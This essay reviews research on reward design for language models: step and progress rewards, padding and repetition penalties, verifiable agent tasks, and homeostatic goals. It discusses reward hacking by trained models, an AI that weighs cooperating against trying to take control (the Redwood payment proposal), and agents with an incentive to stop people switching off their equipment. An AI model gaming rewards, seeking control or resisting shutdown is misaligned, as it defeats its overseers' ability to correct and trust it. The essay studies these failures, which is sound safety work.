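| Sum of scores | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Sum of scores, less 0.5 per step | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.9 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Delta | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Change in score, starting from 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct final answer alone | 1 | 1 |

Gao and colleagues tested the trained models on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Reward used in training | Problems solved |
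|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Final answer | 30.6% |
| Final answer and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Final answer and Clip | 30.3% |
| Final answer and Delta | 30.7% |
| Final answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the first pass through the training questions, and accuracy fell further after that. Clip and Delta clearly prevent the collapse. It is less clear that step scores add anything once they no longer do harm. The best combination beats the final-answer reward by less than a point, and the comparison gives one figure per method with no measure of spread. The combination improved on the final-answer reward in nearly every comparison across six models, but gains from training were small for the strongest models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 83.30% to 83.38%.

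They also tried a learned model that scores only the finished solution. It made no difference (30.57% against 30.58%), presumably because the program that checks the answer already provides that information without error.

### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Labeling steps by hand is very expensive, and until 2024, step scorers trained on automatic labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argued that these scorers measured the wrong thing and proposed rewarding a step for how much it changes the probability of reaching the right answer.

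To estimate that probability, they stop at a partial solution, have a model finish it many times and count how often the answer is right. If three in ten completions are right when they start before a step and five in ten are right when they start after it, the reward for that step is 0.2. Doing this for every step during training would be slow, so they trained a verifier to predict the result.

A step that restates the question doesn't change the probability of reaching a correct answer, so it gets a progress reward of 0. If the reward is the probability itself, the same step gets a high reward when the model completing the solution is strong enough to solve the problem anyway. Setlur and colleagues report that training with this second reward produced models that only rephrased the question.

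The model that finishes the solutions, called the prover, should not be the model in training. The training algorithm already compares what follows each step with what usually follows from the same point, so changes in the trained model's own chance of success add no information. The strongest prover is not the best one either. One family of provers writes K solutions and succeeds if any is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, such a prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The table shows the reward for a step that doubles p.

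| Chance that a single attempt succeeds | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1% to 2% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Rises from 10% to 20% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Giving the prover 32 attempts makes a useful step detectable on the very hard problem, but on the easier one the prover nearly always succeeds whether or not the model has taken the step. In the search experiments, where a verifier picks among candidate steps as the model writes, four attempts (K = 4) generally worked best. In training, a prover with 2 billion parameters worked best for both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models.

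Models trained with the progress reward ended up more than 7 percentage points more accurate than models trained on outcomes alone, and they reached the same accuracy as those models with about a sixth as much training. When combined with search, the progress-trained model also solved some problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

These gains can't come from the total reward. After the last step, the prover's chance of success is 1 or 0, depending on whether the answer is right. So the changes from any point onward add up to the outcome minus the prover's chance at that point. The model's next step can't affect that chance, so rewarding the sum would on average push the model in the same direction as the outcome reward.

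The formula that Setlur and colleagues derive instead credits each step with the eventual outcome and with its own change in the prover's chance of success, but not with later changes. Suppose a step raises that chance from 0.2 to 0.6 and the model then makes an arithmetic slip in the last line. An outcome reward penalizes every step of that solution equally, but the good step still earns 0.4 under the progress reward, so the model is more likely to try it again.

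Policy invariance no longer holds under this design. Suppose one step gives the model a 50% chance of success but lowers the prover's chance by 0.1, while another gives the model a 40% chance and raises the prover's by 0.2. If the two terms have equal weight, the totals are 0.4 and 0.6, and training favours the step that is worse for the model. The theorem that Setlur and colleagues prove accounts for this by guaranteeing less improvement when the model and the prover benefit from different steps, and more when the prover's chance of success depends strongly on which step the model takes.

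### Penalties for repetition and standing still

Padding has remained a problem since then. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several studies in which models added correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote extremely few, without becoming more accurate. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists meaningless repetition and overly short reasoning among the common ways models exploit a reward.

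The two failures may be connected, because a remedy for one can encourage the other. The 2025 survey describes PURE, a method that bases credit on the lowest step score instead of the sum. Ten steps scored at 0.8 then get no more credit than four. But every further step is another chance of a low score, which gives an uncertain model an incentive to write less. Clip also encourages models to write less if its threshold is too high, as the padding table shows.

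Other designers penalise repetition directly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a scorer for a single calculus problem whose answer is 117. A correct answer earns 1, the near miss 118 earns 0.6, and any other answer earns partial credit for its reasoning. The model loses 0.3 if its answer is wrong and the scorer judges that its reasoning keeps repeating itself. The total can't fall below 0, so the penalty shrinks to 0.1 for a model that has earned only 0.1, and to zero for a model that has earned no credit.

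Language models also make this kind of mistake when they write rewards for other agents. In the grid worlds that Wang and colleagues studied, one reward written by a language model gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. Fifty such steps earn as much as a completion reward of 1, before discounting. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues let each reward function store information during an episode, so the language model could write one-time bonuses, such as 0.2 for picking up a key. They point out that a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers, but repeated bonuses do more damage when finishing the task ends the episode.

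Some of the generated rewards may instead penalise stagnation. Like any penalty per step, this can give the agent a reason to end the episode early, for instance by walking into lava. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. In their lava grid, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with no shaping, 38.2% with a language model's first attempt at a reward, and 54.4% with the revised reward.

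Wang and colleagues looked for exploited rewards by flagging any trial run with an average reward above 0.5 and a success rate below 20%. A similar comparison of reward with accuracy would have exposed the padding that Gao and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues' check can also flag rewards that aren't being exploited. In a small rerun of a corridor puzzle, success was 71% with the check and 100% without it. Simulated running tasks have no defined success, so their recorded success rate was always 0. The check therefore flagged every run, and the language model kept removing useful parts of its reward.

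### Long computer tasks with a known answer

If a scorer mistakes empty steps for progress, combining its scores carefully won't prevent problems. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) avoid using a learned scorer. They train language-model agents on long computer tasks, such as repairing a damaged retail database, and build each task backwards from its solution.

A program generates complete and correct data and writes it to files. It then damages the files, for example by deleting or duplicating entries, and records each change. The agent receives only the damaged files and the instructions. The program has the correct result for every stage of the repair, so it can measure progress without a person or a language model as judge. Hu and colleagues generated 1,170 tasks in seven fields this way.

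The potential, Φ, is a weighted sum over checkpoints, with weights that add up to 1. Each checkpoint gets a score from 0 to 1, capped at the lowest score among the checkpoints it depends on. Suppose a table structure has a weight of 0.3, the sales records 0.4 and the monthly totals 0.3, and the totals depend on the records. If the structure is perfect, the records are half right and the totals happen to be perfect, then

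Φ = 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.

If the records are entirely wrong, correct totals earn nothing and Φ is 0.3.

Hu and colleagues admit a task only if Φ equals 1 exactly when a separate, strict checker accepts the files. The untouched files and 14 attempts at cheating must all score 0. Φ also falls if the agent overwrites good work. These tests are stricter than any available for a learned estimate of progress, though 14 attempts can't cover every cheat an agent might discover in training.

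At each turn the agent receives a quarter of the change in Φ, and a reward of 1 if it submits a correct result. Since Φ starts at 0, the total is

reward = 1 if the submission passes, otherwise 0, plus 0.25 × Φ(final state).

### Why the designers gave up policy invariance

Hu and colleagues would have had to count the final potential as zero to keep the optimal policies unchanged. The progress rewards would then have added up to zero on every attempt. The researchers chose not to do this because of how their training method works.

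Hu and colleagues used a method from the group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) family, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. The algorithm reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. If every attempt fails and the reward depends only on passing, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. When each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, a group of eight attempts will all fail 66% of the time. With a 1% chance, they will all fail 92% of the time. Hu and colleagues made 24 attempts per task, which lowers these figures to about 29% and 79%.

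Including the actual final potential, Φ, in the reward makes it possible to rank failed attempts. On each of 12 versions of the database task, Hu and colleagues ran eight attempts with an untrained model and eight with a trained one. None of the 192 attempts passed, so a reward for passing would have been useless, but Φ varied within each of the 24 groups of eight. One attempt by the trained model rebuilt the whole database but never submitted it, which earns 0.25 under this reward instead of 1.25.

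An attempt that passes still earns 1.25 and one that fails earns at most 0.25, but a policy that passes less often can now earn more on average. Suppose a cautious policy passes 20% of the time and otherwise ends with the work almost complete. It averages about 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.45. A bolder policy that passes 30% of the time and otherwise ends with no progress averages 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375. The bolder policy would have to pass more than 36% of the time to earn more than the cautious one.

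The robot arm that wouldn't risk its last step had the same problem, but the problem is milder here because progress has a smaller weight. If an agent at Φ = 0.9 would lose all its progress by failing, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 18%, compared with 45% when progress has a weight of 1. An agent working on files can also often copy them before trying something risky.

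When every attempt in a group fails, the weight of 0.25 doesn't limit the potential's influence. GRPO divides the scores by their spread, so the weight cancels and the model learns from the potential alone. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Yu Wang that agents trained with GRPO collapse when the shaping reward in such groups doesn't match the task. They argue that their shaping reward avoids this problem because Φ measures exact progress towards the known answer.

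### What the progress reward added

The resulting 27-billion-parameter model, TEV-27B, improved on its starting point in several tests. The main test allowed five attempts at each of 18 computing and mathematics tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. TEV-27B solved five tasks at least once, up from three and the same number as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It passed 16% of single attempts, up from 12%, while those two models passed 28%. On 18 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, its single-attempt pass rate rose from 4% to 10%.

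These comparisons reflect both the new tasks and the reward. To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on the same tasks under different rewards. In the table, the graded score gives partial credit from 0 to 1, and the compute used for each training step is in GPU hours.

| Reward | Average graded score | Tasks solved at least once, of 18 | Cost per training step |
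|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.25 | 1 | – |
| Passing only | 0.25 | 1 | 16.7 |
| Passing and Φ at each turn | 0.29 | 1 | 9.7 |
| Passing and change in Φ | 0.29 | 2 | 9.0 |

Giving partial credit saved substantial computation, because under the reward for passing alone, the program had to discard groups in which every attempt scored the same and generate new ones. The gain in ability is harder to judge. Hu and colleagues describe the 9-billion model's improvement as 83%, but it amounts to one more task, and the training settings list only one random seed. One would also expect training with partial credit to raise the average score, whether or not the model gets better at finishing tasks.

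The table gives even weaker evidence for rewarding the change in Φ instead of Φ itself, since the average scores are equal and the two versions also assign credit differently. Each turn got credit for all later progress (γ = 1) when the reward was the change in Φ, but only for the state it produced (γ = 0) when the reward was Φ itself. The latter is essentially the credit that Delta gives, so a model rewarded for Φ itself couldn't collect more by adding up scores over many turns, as Gao and colleagues' model did. With γ = 1, 60 turns at Φ = 0.9 and a weight of 0.25 would have added up to 13.5, far more than the reward of 1 for passing.

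Even with γ = 0, Hu and colleagues found that using Φ itself as the reward led to longer attempts, more of which ran out of room before the agent submitted anything. This is probably because their algorithm compares each attempt, at each turn, with the group's average for the same turn number. Suppose two agents both fail the task. On turn 20, one is idle at Φ = 0.8 and stays there, while the other moves from 0.4 to 0.5 and eventually also reaches 0.8.

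| Credit for turn 20, before the weight of 0.25 | Idle agent | Working agent |
|---|---|---|
| Φ itself, γ = 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Compared with the average | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Change in Φ from this turn on, γ = 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Compared with the average | −0.2 | +0.2 |

When the reward is Φ itself, training reinforces the idle turn and discourages the useful one. Rewarding the change in Φ does the opposite, but it puts agents that work quickly at some disadvantage. An agent already at 0.8 has only 0.2 left to gain, so even a useful turn can score below average when compared with the turns of agents that started slowly. Comparing each turn only with turns that began at a similar Φ would remove that bias. It would also remove most of the idle agent's advantage when the reward is Φ itself, so the test of the two rewards would be fairer.

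## Language models that are meant to stop when they have enough

Some jobs, unlike repairing a database, have no end, because the agent has to keep a quantity at the right level, where too much is as bad as too little. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that such goals make AI systems safer. Past a certain point, more of the quantity brings a penalty, so the agent has less reason to take extreme actions. The paper lists laziness as a desirable trait, because an agent that stops when it has enough causes fewer side effects.

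Pihlakas built eight main test environments on a grid. In one, the agent has to eat enough food but not too much. Another adds drink, which food cannot replace, and others add gold and silver, which the agent can collect without limit. Each need has its own score, so thirst still shows in the scores however much gold the agent collects.

### Two numbers to hold steady

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) adapted the same ideas for language models in *BioBlue*, replacing the grid with text. At each step, the model receives a few numbers and replies with the amount to consume or harvest. It then receives its reward, also as text. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model and task.

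| Task | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Keep one body variable near its target despite random changes | Both models largely succeeded |
| Two targets | Keep two independent variables near their targets | Both often overshot one target without limit |
| Renewable food | Harvest potatoes without slowing their regrowth | One model harvested too little and the other too much |
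| Two growing stocks | Divide up to 10 units a step between two stocks, where each further unit in a stock is worth less | Both often put everything into one stock |

The failures usually began after a period of success, and the models seldom recovered. Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how many runs failed. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averages over many runs would hide the pattern, since each failure starts at a different step. That is a good reason not to average the numbers, but a count of failed runs would still have been useful, even if rough. Five failures in ten runs, for example, are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

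The most extreme run that they published comes from GPT-4o mini on the task with two targets, A and B.

| Step | Amount consumed for A and B | A, compared with its target | B, compared with its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 and 0 | +4 | +301 |
| 31 | 0 and 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 32 | 0 and 20 | +10 | +327 |
| 33 | 0 and 25 | +7 | +354 |
| 99 | 0 and 325 | −6 | +10,984 |
| 100 | 6 and 0 | +3 | +10,978 |

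The model couldn't choose negative amounts, so after overshooting it could only consume nothing and wait for random changes to bring B down. In the published excerpts, those changes never exceed 7 units a step, so B would take more than 1,500 steps to return from 10,984 even if every change lowered it.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose interpret such runs as a reversion to unbounded maximisation of a single objective. This interpretation doesn't fit the data very well. Food was unlimited, so a model maximising B could have requested a million units at once. GPT-4o mini instead raised the amount by 5 each time, with a few interruptions, which looks more like continuing a number sequence. The model also kept responding to A. When A was 6 units short at step 99, the model consumed exactly 6 units for it at the next step. In all three published excerpts in which B keeps rising, A stays within 12 units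 of its target.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest copying as one explanation: the model predicts its next choice from its recent choices and gives too little weight to the instructions. They also suggest that long repetition pushes a model's internal state towards erratic behaviour, as boredom or stress might in a person. Their third suggestion is that training adds up separate goals with fixed weights, so a model can score as well by putting everything into one goal as by balancing them.

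An experimenter could test the first explanation by deleting the history halfway through a failing run and giving the model only the current numbers. If its choices became sensible again, it had been copying itself. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) offers some indirect support for that explanation. Recent models that had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund kept to this goal under pressure, but when their history came from a weaker agent that had drifted away from the goal, they often drifted too.

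### What prompting leaves untested

These models received the reward only as a line of text, and it did not update their weights. The results therefore measure how well two models followed a target from instructions and feedback, which may be very different from how a model would behave after training on a homeostatic reward. Yoshida and colleagues did train four-legged agents on such a reward, and the agents kept two nutrients under control while also learning to walk.

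The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the failures. Every prompt told the model to optimise for the best rewards, which might itself encourage large numbers. The prompt for two targets did mention a tolerance range within which deviations carry no penalty, but it didn't spell out that too much is harmful. On the task with two stocks, one added sentence about the benefit of balance improved the results notably. (It wasn't always enough. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini put all 10 units into the same stock from the sixth step onward.)

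Both models date from 2024 and were cheaper versions in their families, and *BioBlue* includes no newer ones. Some evidence suggests that stronger models would do better. *Technical Report* (2025) tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal by having them work towards a different goal before they were supposed to return to the original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. But neither study of drift gave an agent a quantity to hold steady, so a model that did well in them might still overshoot.

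### Paying an AI to stay satisfied

A designer may also give an AI a satisfiable goal by accident. Training on scores, for instance, might leave an AI wanting to score well, whether or not it does the work properly. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that developers grant such wishes when doing so takes few resources, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control.

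For example, developers could give the AI full reward for every task, plus a small bonus for good work. If the AI wants the training update that goes with the reward, developers could compute the update without applying it to the deployed model. The AI would then gain little by cheating or seizing control, and would lose a lot if caught.

The essay sets out a way to find the right payment. Suppose the best cheap outcome is worth 1 to the AI and the outcome after getting caught is worth 0. Developers look for a guaranteed payment that the AI likes as much as a 99% chance of the best outcome, which means that the payment is worth 0.99. Let q be the probability, in the AI's view, that developers will keep their promise, and let p be its chance of success if it tries to take control. Then

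value of cooperating = 0.99q

value of trying to take control = p.

A satisfiable goal removes an AI's reason to try to take control when it is unlikely to succeed. If such an AI fully trusts the developers, it will cooperate unless its chance of success is above 99%. If its trust in them, q, is 0.8, the threshold falls to about 79%. By comparison, an AI with an unlimited goal might expect control to bring a thousand times as much as cooperation, and it would then try at any chance above 0.1%.

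The author recommends this mainly for an AI that largely wants to help and can't yet plausibly overpower its developers, but whose wish to score well makes its safety research sloppy. People can't check much of that research, so developers can't fix the problem by rewarding it more carefully. The author compares the AI to a hungry dog, which works well for treats while the trainer controls all the food but loses interest once it finds a spilled bag of food. A dog that has already been fed might be more helpful when the trainer isn't watching.

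The wish must also be one that developers can in fact satisfy without giving up much. A wish for a high score on the present task qualifies, but a wish to influence the deployed model's weights, or for reward as a means to long-term power, does not. The author regards avoiding unintended wishes as the main defence, and recommends that developers test whether granting such wishes makes an AI less useful before they adopt the practice widely.

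### Less effort and more ambition

The admitted drawbacks are substantial. An AI that already has most of what it wants may stop trying. Wanting more reward might keep it working after its code fails the tests for the tenth time. Developers could train it to keep trying, but the same training might make it want more, so that a reward that used to satisfy it no longer does. Pihlakas counts such laziness as a safety feature, but here it is a drawback, and a developer under commercial pressure may be tempted to withhold the reward again.

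The other serious drawback arises when an AI has mixed motives. Suppose that 90% of its unintended motivation is a wish for reward and 10% is a wish for power. Once the developers satisfy the wish for reward, the wish for power has far more influence over what the AI does. The AI still doesn't want to lose its reward, so it is more cautious than an AI that cares only about power. But developers would need good evidence that nearly all its unintended wishes are easy to satisfy, which is much harder to get than evidence that one of them is.

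Even finding out which cheap things a model wants may be difficult. The author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It chose the donation in one trial and declined to choose in the other, and both times it denied having hidden wishes. Its choice of the donation reveals little, because the author had accidentally made the donation at least as good as the gamble. An AI may also doubt any promise developers make, because they control so much of what it sees.

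The essay argues for paying an AI but doesn't test whether payment changes the AI's behaviour. The author doesn't expect payment to restrain an AI that is vastly more powerful than humanity.

### Enough is never quite certain

Nick Bostrom raised a deeper objection to satisfiable goals in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, because it might have miscounted. It can always make success a little more likely by counting again, building better sensors or guarding the pile, so it has a reason to keep acquiring resources long after it has enough paperclips.

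Stuart Armstrong made a related argument in 2011 about satisficers, agents that accept any plan they expect to turn out well enough. A plan to get as much as possible also meets that standard, so nothing in a satisficer's goal rules it out or stops the satisficer from turning itself into a maximiser.

Suppose an AI system has to keep the water in a reservoir between two levels. Its drive is 0 when the water is in range and 1 otherwise. With the present pumps, the water is in range 99% of the time. Ten times as much equipment would raise this to 99.9%. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and the water starts in range.

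| | Level right 99% of the time | Level right 99.9% of the time | Gain from the extra equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return under state reward, −D | −1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected return under drive reduction | −0.01 | −0.001 | 0.009 |

Each figure in the second row is 1 − γ times the one above it, which follows from the return identity when the starting drive is 0. The gain is still positive, so the agent is better off with the equipment under either reward, provided the equipment doesn't lower its return in some other way. Another tenfold increase would add 0.09 in the first row and 0.0009 in the second.

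An effort penalty of 0.5 for acquiring the equipment will stop an agent on drive reduction from acquiring it, but not an agent on state reward. As before, this is only a difference of scale, since a larger penalty would stop the agent on state reward too. Without discounting, an agent on drive reduction would have a reason to secure the right level only at the end of the episode.

The agent also has an incentive to ensure the level stays right. Suppose the equipment never fails, but at each step there is a 0.1% chance that someone turns the pumps off for good. Removing this risk is worth about 9.1 under state reward and 0.091 under drive reduction, ten times as much as the better equipment in the first example. The agent therefore has a reason to stop anyone who might turn off the pumps, even though it needs only a modest amount of water.

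The same reasoning applies to the AI that Redwood Research would pay. Cooperation is worth 0.99 to it. If it had a 99.9% chance of successfully taking control, it would gain 0.009 by trying. Payment can therefore deter an AI from a risky attempt but not from an almost certain one. This means payment protects people best while the AI is still weak.

The runaway numbers in *BioBlue* are not evidence for this objection. GPT-4o mini was moving B away from its target, which is not what an agent trying to keep it there would do. The kind of agent Bostrom has in mind would hold both numbers on target and pass the test easily. Its excessive effort wouldn't show, because the test gives it no way to acquire spare supplies or interfere with the person in charge.

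### Putting a price on certainty

The most direct reply is to charge the agent for effort. Let r be the amount of equipment, with 1 for the present amount, and suppose the chance that the level is wrong at any step is 0.01/r. If each unit of equipment costs c per step, the total cost per step is

0.01/r + cr,

which is lowest at r = √(0.01/c). With c = 0.0001 the agent stops at ten units of equipment and a certainty of 99.9%. With c a hundred times smaller it goes on to a hundred units, and with c = 0 it never stops. The price also has to cover everything done on the agent's behalf. If only its own actions count, the agent can start another program with one cheap action and let that program do unlimited work.

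The size of the penalty for resetting their own needs mattered a good deal for Metoyer's maze agents. On a small grid, the reset was worth only about 0.01 to the best policy. Yet a penalty of 0.01 per reset, unlike one of 0.1, left only 3 of 20 agents able to solve the full maze. These agents failed because they learned poorly, so the result supports the reply only loosely. In another set of runs, 11 of 20 agents solved the maze with the task reward alone, but only 1 of 20 did when they also received a drive-reduction reward and could reset their needs without a penalty.

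Pihlakas puts more weight on having several competing needs. If an agent must balance water against power, and extra pumps use power, it will stop adding pumps when the power shortage becomes the bigger problem. He expects this balancing to make it impossible for agents to game the scoring in his environments. But Metoyer's agents had three needs, and a single action reset them all.

Having several needs can also strengthen the incentive. Suppose an agent has ten needs and meets each one 99% of the time, independently of the others. It meets all ten at once 90.4% of the time. If outside resources raised each figure to 99.9%, it would meet all ten 99.0% of the time, a gain of 8.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a single need. Competition between needs restrains the agent only when they draw on the same limited supply, or when one of them is a limit on the resources the agent controls,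 which is another form of penalty on effort.

A tolerance range removes most of the reward for needless precision. Suppose a level varies around its target in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. If the penalty is the squared distance from the target, it averages 4. Halving the standard deviation lowers the average to 1, and halving it again lowers it to 0.25, so the agent keeps gaining from finer control. If the penalty instead applies only when the level is more than 5 from the target, it applies about 1.2% of the time. One halving reduces that to less than one in a million, so a second gains almost nothing, and even a very small penalty for effort will outweigh the gain. A tolerance range doesn't prevent the person at the pump switch from moving the level out of range.

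A designer could apply a tolerance to the probability as well, so that the agent treats every plan with at least a 99% chance of success as equally good and chooses the cheapest. In the reservoir example, the agent would keep its present pumps and have no reason to resist the person at the switch as long as the overall chance stayed above 99%. This answers Armstrong's point better than a plain threshold does, because the agent now has a reason to prefer the modest plan. It still depends on the agent's estimates, so an agent that wrongly puts its chance at 98% will look for more equipment. The cheapest plan may also be cheapest only because the designer forgot to include some harm to other people in its cost.

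*BioBlue* had a tolerance range and two needs, but it did not penalize consumption or offer extra resources that would make the targets safer. A better test of the objection would train a language model to hold a quantity within a range, then offer it free backup supplies and see how many it takes. Repeating the test with a small reward penalty for each backup would show whether the model stops when taking another would lower its expected reward.
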